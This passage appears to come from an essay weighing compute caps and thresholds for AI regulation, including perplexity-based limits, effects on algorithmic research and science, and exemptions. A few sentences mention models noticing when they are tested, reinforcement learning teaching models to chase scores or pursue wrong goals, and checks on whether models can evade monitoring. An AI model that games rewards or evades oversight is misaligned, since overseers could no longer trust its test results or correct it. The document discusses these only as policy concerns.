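The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that these problems undermine thresholds altogether. In Ansari's summary, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and not always upward, and thresholds ignore what developers do with a model after training. GPT-4.5 and o3 are good evidence for the first claim. They don't show that compute is useless as a rough guide, since both models are far above anything a small laboratory could have built from nothing in the same year.

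Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a more economic argument in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from the spring of 2024. American banking law regulates banks according to their size, and although this distorts their behaviour, banks do generally want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is a cost that every developer wants to reduce anyway, and a threshold gives them one more reason. Ball's example is a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly one-eighteenth of the parameters. (Parameters are only half of the formula for training compute, so the saving in FLOP may have been smaller.)

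Ball concludes that a regulator has two bad options. It can keep raising the threshold along with the frontier, which would cover only the largest companies while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities unobserved. Or it can leave the threshold at about 10^26, and cheaper computing will eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. He would stop using compute to trigger regulation of models and rely on existing law, voluntary technical standards and agreed methods of safety testing, though he would still allow reporting requirements at the frontier.

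The second prediction has not come true so far. By late 2026 the fixed threshold covered too few models rather than too many, missing most of a leading company's models from that year. Efficiency, which Ball stressed, had improved faster than cheap computing had spread.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, defends thresholds as Heim and Koessler do, as a filter that decides which models to test, and adds an argument about cost. Without the filter, either every start-up would have to pay for the tests or no developer would. The law could deal with models like o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or by covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The article also argued that the frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training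 compute, which was a stronger argument in 2024 than it is now. The filter still makes sense, but the threshold needs regular revision.

Experts disagree about whether to raise or lower compute thresholds. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering thresholds for large developers to 10^25, a change McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

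The two proposals suit different purposes. The compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a threshold that follows the largest runs has to rise about fourfold a year. A threshold that follows one fixed capability has to fall by a factor of about six a year, on Ho and colleagues' central estimate. If both started at the same level, they would be nearly 600 times apart after two years. A regulator looking for abilities that no model has yet shown would want the rising threshold, while one worried about the spread of a known ability would want the falling one.

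### Other yardsticks

Capability tests measure something closer to danger than compute does, but their results are imprecise. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scores 158.6 and its successor, GPT-5.5 Pro, scores 161.7. The ranges of uncertainty are about 156 to 161 and 159 to 165, so a limit of 160 could not clearly separate the two. Models are also getting better at noticing when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour during tests harder to interpret.

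Measures of company size and spending are easy to apply, but Transformer's defence of thresholds argues that user numbers and spending track performance less well than compute does, and that regulators often cannot measure them until after release. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting all the compute that a company uses to improve its models. Unlike a limit on single runs, this could not be avoided by splitting one large run into many smaller ones. Somebody would have to decide which work counts, and Westover and Sheffield would rather include harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up AI.

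Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 is to base limits partly on perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI's score of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to about 2.0. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level that none will pass until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he did not name a first limit or a date, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backs the idea.

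A limit based on perplexity would address one weakness of compute limits. If a better algorithm produces a stronger pre-trained model from the same number of operations, the model's perplexity falls, which brings it closer to the limit, while its FLOP count stays the same.

The Free Press Journal lists the drawbacks that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Laboratories use different training data and different test text, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not translate directly into the tasks people care about, and it misses improvements that come after pre-training. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, so it is hard to say how much a given fall means. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the lowest achievable loss were 0.60, but only about 17% if it were 0.30.

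Kaplan's reply shows how much leaving out later training matters. The table gives his figures for four OpenAI models, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
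| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable by 12 points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously. Measuring total training compute, including reinforcement learning, would capture at least some of the work behind that improvement.

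Kaplan also expects a limit on loss alone to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, checks on whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the companies. All of these require access to the models. So does measuring perplexity, because an outsider cannot work out a model's loss from its chips or electricity use. A treaty between rivals that relied on any of these measures would need inspectors inside each other's laboratories.

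## Whether a cap would also slow better algorithms

The estimates of how long a fixed cap would last assume that researchers under it would find better methods as fast as they do now. But researchers test new methods by training models, so the cap might slow them down too.

Both sides need to know how much a cap would slow the search for better algorithms. If researchers can find better methods with little compute, a cap leaves most of their work unaffected, which weakens the objection that it stifles research (premise 7). But then premise 3, that better algorithms do not make up for missing compute, fails sooner, and the cap stops working within a few years. If better methods take a lot of compute to find, the cap lasts longer, but it also blocks methods that would have made harmless AI cheaper. An opponent who says that algorithms will soon make any cap irrelevant, and also that the cap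 will choke off research into algorithms, is assuming that better methods take both little compute and a lot of compute to find, and so is a supporter who promises a lasting cap and undisturbed research.

### What past innovations cost to find

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) used the papers on two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to list 36 pre-training innovations their developers had used. For each innovation, he totaled the operations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including test versions with a part removed, and recorded the hardware's speed. The table gives five examples, with the time one H100 would need at 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

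| Innovation | Year | What it does | FLOP | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 6 hours |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of modern language models | 4 × 10^19 | 28 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Uses a chip's memory more efficiently | 6.2 × 10^20 | 18 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Balance a model's size against its training text | 1.05 × 10^23 | 8 years |
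| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.85 × 10^23 | 31 years |

Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute. Most of these do the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers could check that the answer was still right without training a whole model. Some of the nine did need many chips at once. ZeRO, which introduced a method of dividing a model's memory among chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

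Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. A limit on total operations equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

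The treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out none of the 36, since even multi-token prediction stayed below it across all of its experiments. Twelve of the 36 passed 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the treaty would require official approval. Fewer than twelve would actually have needed approval, because the treaty's thresholds apply to single runs and Barnett's totals combine many.

But the experiments are getting bigger. Excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no training, the FLOP used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% range: 1.9 to 3.4), much faster than chips got cheaper. Seven of the eight innovations dated 2024 took more than 10^22 FLOP. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But some of this growth probably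 reflects how much compute researchers had available rather than how much they needed.

The catalogue has errors in both directions. Papers rarely report failed experiments, so the compute used to find these methods was higher than the totals show, and confirming a method on larger models often takes more compute than the original research. Barnett also had to leave out closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which often run the largest experiments, and he chose to exclude post-training, the source of much recent progress. But researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas earlier, so they might still have found some of the methods above the limit.

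The catalogue's biggest weakness for judging a cap is that it gives every innovation equal weight, so the half that would have survived the cap could contain most of the value or very little of it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much compute individual innovations saved. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To break this number down by innovation, they ran ablation experiments, in which they replaced one modern component with an older version, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

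Most components saved less than 2-fold. All the tested components saved less than 10-fold in total, and published estimates suggest that the untested innovations would add less than another 10-fold. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but a model with all of the improvements gained only 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gains to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the run. The first was replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer. When they trained both types at several sizes, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The improvements made to Transformers since 2017, however, saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The second change was adopting the Chinchilla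 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text.

They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The Transformer contributes 352-fold, Chinchilla 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

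So two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gains. If this is right, much of the apparent steady flow of new algorithms came from developers using a few good methods in ever larger runs. A cap would directly stop that source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

However, their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, while Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes the result seriously but objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because gains might depend on scale differently at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the gains if the difference between the LSTM and Transformer trends is 25% larger or smaller. They concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow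 the gap, and their experiments cover innovations only up to 2023, before reasoning models.

Better training data is a rival explanation. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired each year's public model design from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public collection of text. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7. One H100 could do a run of that size in seven hours, so no proposed cap would prevent people from testing data this way. The gains from data might be smaller in frontier models, which have enough capacity to learn from messier text. The experimenters also think better designs mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOP cannot measure.

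Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, reduces it by a factor of 7 to 11. Both are compute-dependent. They estimate a factor of only about 1.7 for each of two compute-independent methods: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, which record where each token is in the text.

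They also tested several methods on two small models. The table shows how much each one improved efficiency, with 1.00 meaning no change.

| Method | Type | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
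| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query attention and sparse attention, which reduce the work of relating tokens to each other, hurt the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. That fits the theory, but neither method beat the baseline, so the claim that they bring large gains at scale still depends on other researchers' results. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half of their combined advantage when the model doubled in size, which fits the theory less well.

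Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware restrictions would slow progress without stopping it. Josephson, one of the group, emphasizes the slowing more in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), arguing that the largest advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. But in their joint paper, the group writes that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments.

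### Finding a method and profiting from it

Barnett measured the compute needed to discover a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much a method saves at different scales, so both findings can be true. By Barnett's count, the Transformer's inventors used 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips that were far slower than H100s. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer reduces the compute needed 352-fold in a training run about 300 times that size. A cap could therefore still allow researchers to discover a method like the Transformer but limit what anyone gains from it.

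How much a cap would limit the gains from better algorithms depends on its level. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is well above the size of training run at which Gundlach and colleagues made their estimate, so developers would keep the compute savings they already get from the Transformer. They would lose only the further savings that come with larger runs.

A cap could slow research most by making it harder to check that new methods work on larger models, which developers must do before they can benefit from them. Before Chinchilla, developers followed a rule that gave too much of their compute to model size and too little to training text. The rule was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small, and the paper that corrected it used 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

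Research on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, shows how hard it can be to check whether a new algorithm is better. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers and found that many reported gains came from poor tuning of the older method. The best new optimisers did save compute, but their advantage shrank as models grew, to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. However, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that one family of optimisers keeps its gains in larger models if researchers carry the settings over from small models correctly. If such methods work generally, researchers under a cap could learn more from small runs.

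One optimiser in this family, Muon, began in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the contest's hardware is eight H100s, the same as the stricter of Barnett's hardware caps. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that developers have since adopted Muon widely. It adds that accurately measuring how well a pre-training method works on a frontier model may require spending millions of dollars on compute.

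Some new methods can be checked without a frontier run. Josephson thinks experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s probably give leading laboratories enough information to spot promising compute-dependent methods. A hundred H100s running for a month perform about 10^23 operations, a tenth of the treaty cap. The treaty would still require approval for a run that size and, because of its 16-chip limit, a monitored site. The approval rule and the hardware limit would therefore matter more for research into algorithms than the cap itself.

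### Whether chips or researchers set the pace

A laboratory short of chips might make up for it with more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well this substitution works, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to staff. They fitted the equation

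ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, is high if the two inputs can replace each other and zero if researchers need a fixed amount of compute each. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that whenever wages doubled relative to the price of compute, the laboratories used about six times as much compute per employee. On this evidence, a laboratory under a cap could replace much of the missing compute with people.

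The answer reversed when Whitfill and Wu assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. They measured compute by how many near-frontier experiments it could pay for:

number of experiments ∝ research compute ÷ training compute

The second estimate of σ was −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. But it used only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

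In the second equation, near-frontier experiments take more compute over time because frontier runs keep growing. If a cap stopped that growth but left companies free to buy chips, each company could run more experiments near the cap every year. This would help research but weaken the cap, because the experiments would improve the models that the cap allows. A limit on hardware, or on all the compute a company uses for research, would not have this effect.

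Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers how far an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could speed up progress in AI software with a fixed amount of compute. The usual economic formula has a parameter ρ, which is below zero when researchers and compute need each other. If the two have equal weight, the limit is:

maximum speed-up = 2^(−1/ρ)

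At ρ = −0.2 this is 32, close to Forethought's figure of about 30, but at ρ = −1 it is only 2. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still calls the evidence on compute mixed. A compute bottleneck could therefore exist without preventing a very large acceleration.

People are no longer the only researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments on eight research problems, with 40 hours of H100 time for each. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so the test measured only how well the models chose experiments and interpreted results. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempt with 2.3 times less compute (the 95% range is 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' advantage has doubled about every three months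 since December 2025.

If AI models can get the same results from fewer experiments, a hardware cap restricts research less each year. But the final scores, which ignore how much compute a model used, have doubled only about every 15 months and show no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that fit on one chip and give quick feedback, so the result does not show that an AI researcher could do without large experiments when a method has to work at scale.

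Other tests of AI agents that do research give conflicting evidence about the role of compute. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) presents an agent that kept finding improvements to a small language model over a week on one chip, and predicts that available compute will limit discovery more than human researchers do. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents did no better after switching from older chips to eight H100s. The average score an automated reviewer gave their papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the experimenters blamed poor experimental design.

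METR's agents, working on the contest that produced Muon, spent 70–90% of their budget on experiments in most runs. METR thinks a better set-up would have cut that cost without improving the best result. The agents were more cost-effective than people only up to budgets of about $3,000, so at that stage they seem to have lacked good ideas more than chips. Two researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) think the difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones, which depends partly on judgement and partly on having enough compute to test them.

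The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Researchers were using Codex, the company's coding agent, more than before, but they also had more compute, so the record does not show which mattered more. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that deliberate experiments are the best way to get better evidence. A laboratory could, for instance, give some teams less compute and compare how quickly the teams improve their methods.

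## What useful research would lose under a cap

Improving algorithms is only one of the things researchers do with AI chips. Biologists use them to model proteins and genomes, forecasters use them to predict the weather, and mathematicians increasingly work with models that AI companies have trained. Premise 7 of the case against limits is that a cap would take some of this work away. For that loss to weigh heavily against a cap, four claims have to hold:

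- Some useful work needs more compute than the cap allows.
- Researchers cannot do that work more cheaply, or with models that already exist.
- Exemptions for useful work would fail.
- The lost work is worth a great deal.

Opponents of caps don't always distinguish them from thresholds that only trigger reporting. Frazier and Reddie (2025) warn in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* that strict compute thresholds may stifle innovation in climate modelling, materials science and public health, but they name no model in those fields that a threshold has delayed.

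### How much compute scientific models take

Many scientific models have published compute totals. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) gives them for several models trained on protein sequences, and *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) gives them for models trained on brain scans. AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B* lists the total for a newer protein model from Biohub, a research organisation. Biohub has opened the model to researchers, along with a program that uses it to predict protein structures. The totals for general models come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), which covers small open models, and from Epoch AI.

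Three of the scientific models need a calculation. Evo, a genome model, has 7 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion nucleotides (the letters of DNA), according to *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*. At six operations per parameter per nucleotide, that is about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest version of its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters. If it learned from the 9.3 trillion nucleotides that *Beyond the Black Box* reports for a smaller version, its total is:

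6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast for about four weeks on 32 of Google's own chips. Each chip can perform at most 2.75 × 10^14 operations per second, so the run took at most 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Model | Subject | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^24? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM-111M | Brain scans | 2.1 × 10^20 | No | No | No |
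| ESM2-150M | Proteins | about 10^21 | No | No | No |
| ProtBERT | Proteins | 6 × 10^21 | No | No | No |
| Evo | Genomes | about 1.3 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| GraphCast | Weather | at most 2.1 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| ESMC 6B | Proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| Evo 2, largest version | Genomes | about 2.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Trinity Large | General | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
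| Qwen3-8B | General | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | General | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | General | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | General | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the scientific models in the table, a cap of 10^24 would have stopped only the largest Evo 2, and a cap of 10^25 would have stopped none. In mid-2025, Epoch AI did a broader search for models above 10^25 in biology, audio and game-playing and found none that developers had disclosed. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, belongs to a group of specialised models that use even less compute. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these use about a tenth as much as the largest protein language models.

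In the proposed treaty, the approval rule, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, would affect more scientists than the ban. The developers of Evo, ESMC 6B and possibly GraphCast would have needed an official's approval.

The table describes past models, and scientific models are growing too. Epoch AI found that the compute behind the largest protein language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. At that rate, a successor to ESMC 6B would reach the treaty cap in little more than a year:

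years = ln(10^24 ÷ (2.37 × 10^23)) ÷ ln(3.7) ≈ 1.1

Researchers disagree about how much biologists would lose under such a cap. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 such models, concludes that the amount and quality of data limit the field more than compute does. However, Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* reports that its models' knowledge of protein structure improved predictably with training compute over several orders of magnitude. Both could be right, since a model can keep improving on one measure while a shortage of laboratory data limits what biologists can do with it.

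A specialised model can also do better than a bigger one. *Beyond the Black Box* compared how well several programs distinguished harmful mutations from harmless ones among 39 variants of one gene. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the smaller version of Evo 2 scored 0.71, and AlphaMissense, which Google DeepMind built for this task, scored 0.94. The gap is uncertain with so few variants, but specialised models like AlphaMissense can do at least some of the work with less compute.

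### Science that runs on general models

A cap would probably harm science more by limiting general models than by limiting specialist scientific ones. In *Compounding Intelligence*, a study for the free-market Mercatus Center, Qureshi (2024) judged that specialist systems such as AlphaFold had been more important to science than language models, which mainly helped researchers with grant applications and other routine tasks. That was a fair judgement in 2024, but OpenAI's recent results in mathematics have made it out of date.

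General models also do work that research assistants used to do. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to extract details of the chips mentioned in 13,921 conference papers, after checking its answers against 400 papers that people had read. Epoch AI similarly used one of OpenAI's smaller models to screen about 34,000 papers for its biology survey, and one of Google's to collect the details. People could have done both jobs, but much more slowly.

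A cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out the DeepSeek model, since its close relative DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that limit. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would very probably have prevented OpenAI's mathematical results, at least until better methods made them possible with less compute. Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-4o, a much weaker model, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Science would have lost much less so far under a cap of 10^26. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that, and Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, according to Transformer. The loss to science therefore depends heavily on the level of the cap, and a good argument against a cap of 10^24 may be weak against one of 10^26.

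### What existing models could still do

Supporters of limits reply that a cap on new training leaves existing models in use. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that businesses could keep finding uses for today's models and researchers could keep studying them. She thinks these models alone could transform science and medicine.

Biology offers some support for this. About one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey were built on an existing model. The most common was ESM-2, a family of protein models from 2022, which developers used as the basis for 58 of the surveyed models. The survey covers models released since September 2024, so biologists were still finding new uses for ESM-2 years after its release.

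In mathematics, by contrast, more time with the old models was apparently not enough. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year before a stronger model began to solve them. Rodriguez's reply covers only the benefits that come from using an existing model better, not those that require a new one.

A cap also needs a rule about further training of existing models. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP and includes a model's original training, a hospital that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B on medical records would break it. The cap could exempt small amounts of further training, but reinforcement learning has produced large gains from what began as small additions. An exemption that protects this kind of research would therefore also leave open a route to more capable models.

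### Who would be bound at each level

Almost no university laboratory would reach any of the proposed caps. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The papers that gave a number used a median of four chips, and in a survey of authors the median project lasted 123 days. Even if all four chips were H100s and ran without a break for the whole project, the total would be:

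4 × (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × (1.06 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a sixtieth of the treaty cap, and real projects divide it among many runs. The figures are uncertain because only about one paper in six reported the number of chips used. When Hao and colleagues asked the researchers behind 140 papers, 46% said they had used more chips than the paper showed. But the true number of chips would have to be dozens of times higher to change the conclusion.

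*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey with the same result. A typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more. The paper adds that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia. Public programmes help somewhat. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which shares computing with US researchers, supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years.

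Academics can do influential work with few chips. Chen and colleagues ranked language-research papers by the computing power of the hardware they reported. The top fifth accounted for 84–90% of the total power but only 27–32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic and other differences, papers with ten times as much hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations on average. Citations are a crude measure of value, though, and a paper on a small experiment may have depended on somebody else's large model.

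A cap would affect universities through their dependence on models that companies train. Only 13% of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied were about pre-training. Most examined how existing models behave or how to adapt them, and the models they used most were Meta's Llama family. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, academics could have run nearly all their own experiments, but they would not have had Llama 3.1 405B to work with because Meta could not have trained it.

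A cap on hardware would affect universities more directly. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is plenty for a typical project but much less than a shared university cluster has. Research could continue on the cluster, but the university would have to accept monitoring.

The number of companies affected rises quickly as the cap falls. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has only two models with estimated total training compute above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI has since estimated Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run it knows of. The mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers including the French start-up Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

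A cap of 10^24 would also rule out some small models. Qwen3-8B has only 8 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop, but it exceeds the cap because Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Trinity Large, from the start-up Arcee AI, exceeds it too. Most small models would fall below the cap, since only these two of the 15 open models listed in *ÜberWeb* are above 10^24. But all 15 are above 10^22, so their developers would have needed approval under the treaty.

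### Large firms and small ones

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that established companies often welcome regulation because they can afford its costs and new competitors cannot. It adds that rules based on model size or computing resources favour large firms over newcomers with more efficient methods.

The second claim seems backwards for a reporting threshold. A newcomer with a more efficient method needs less compute, so it is more likely to stay below the threshold and not have to report. Belfield replies more generally that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, that they do so once or twice a year, and that compliance would be a small fraction of their development spending. California also protects small firms by applying its heaviest duties only to companies above a certain revenue.

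This protection weakens if the threshold stays fixed while training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 (range 61 to 528) by 2030. Some of the later models would come from firms that find compliance expensive. The projection assumed training compute would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and Anthropic's reliance on smaller runs in 2026 suggests the projection may be too high.

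A cap could entrench large firms much more than a threshold would. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^25 operations but lets companies keep the models they have. Companies that passed the limit before the ban could keep selling those models, while no start-up could train one on the same scale. Better algorithms would eventually let newcomers catch up, but the established firms could use the same algorithms, and their older models could generate training data for new ones. The government could instead withdraw existing models above the limit. That would treat firms equally, but supporters of a cap could no longer argue that science can carry on with the models it has.

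### Exempting science

The obvious way to protect research is to exempt it. New York's law already exempts accredited universities, and this barely weakens it because universities don't train models near 10^26 operations. An exemption from a cap would have to cover larger runs, including those by companies, and that would give developers a reason to abuse it.

An exemption would be easiest to justify for models trained on narrow data. A weather-forecasting model trained only on weather records cannot write malware, and an inspector can check the training data to confirm what it learned from. Frazier and Reddie want regulators to pay more attention to training data in any case, and they propose that developers disclose how field-specific the data is, where it came from and how they selected it. The exemption would depend on inspectors having access to the developer's files.

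Biology is a harder case for an exemption because it promises some of the largest medical benefits and also carries some of the clearest dangers. President Biden's order, which Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examines, set a lower reporting threshold for biological models instead of exempting them, and ESMC 6B would have crossed it. Developers of biology models also take fewer precautions than developers of frontier language models. Epoch AI's survey found documented safeguards on 95% of the frontier language models it covered and on 1.4% of the rest. Exempting biology would free the models with the fewest safeguards from the cap, though most of them may not need many.

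An exemption for science may be impossible to write for general models. The training that helps a model prove theorems also helps it reason about computer code, and a company could truthfully describe its next frontier model as a tool for mathematics. Officials could instead approve training runs one at a time, but they would have to judge what a model will be able to do before it exists. They could also let a monitored public laboratory train large models for scientists, which would control access to the models but not make them less capable.

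Case-by-case approval burdens researchers even when their requests are granted. Such a system can work. The US government's ACCESS programme, which allocates computing time to researchers, approves small requests quickly and puts large ones through a competitive review. But Allen and Taufer point out that from 2014 to 2023 the leading research universities supplied about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. They also say that researchers with little administrative support have to do the paperwork themselves. A licensing scheme would probably suit universities that already have staff to write applications.

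### Whether a cap would free chips for research

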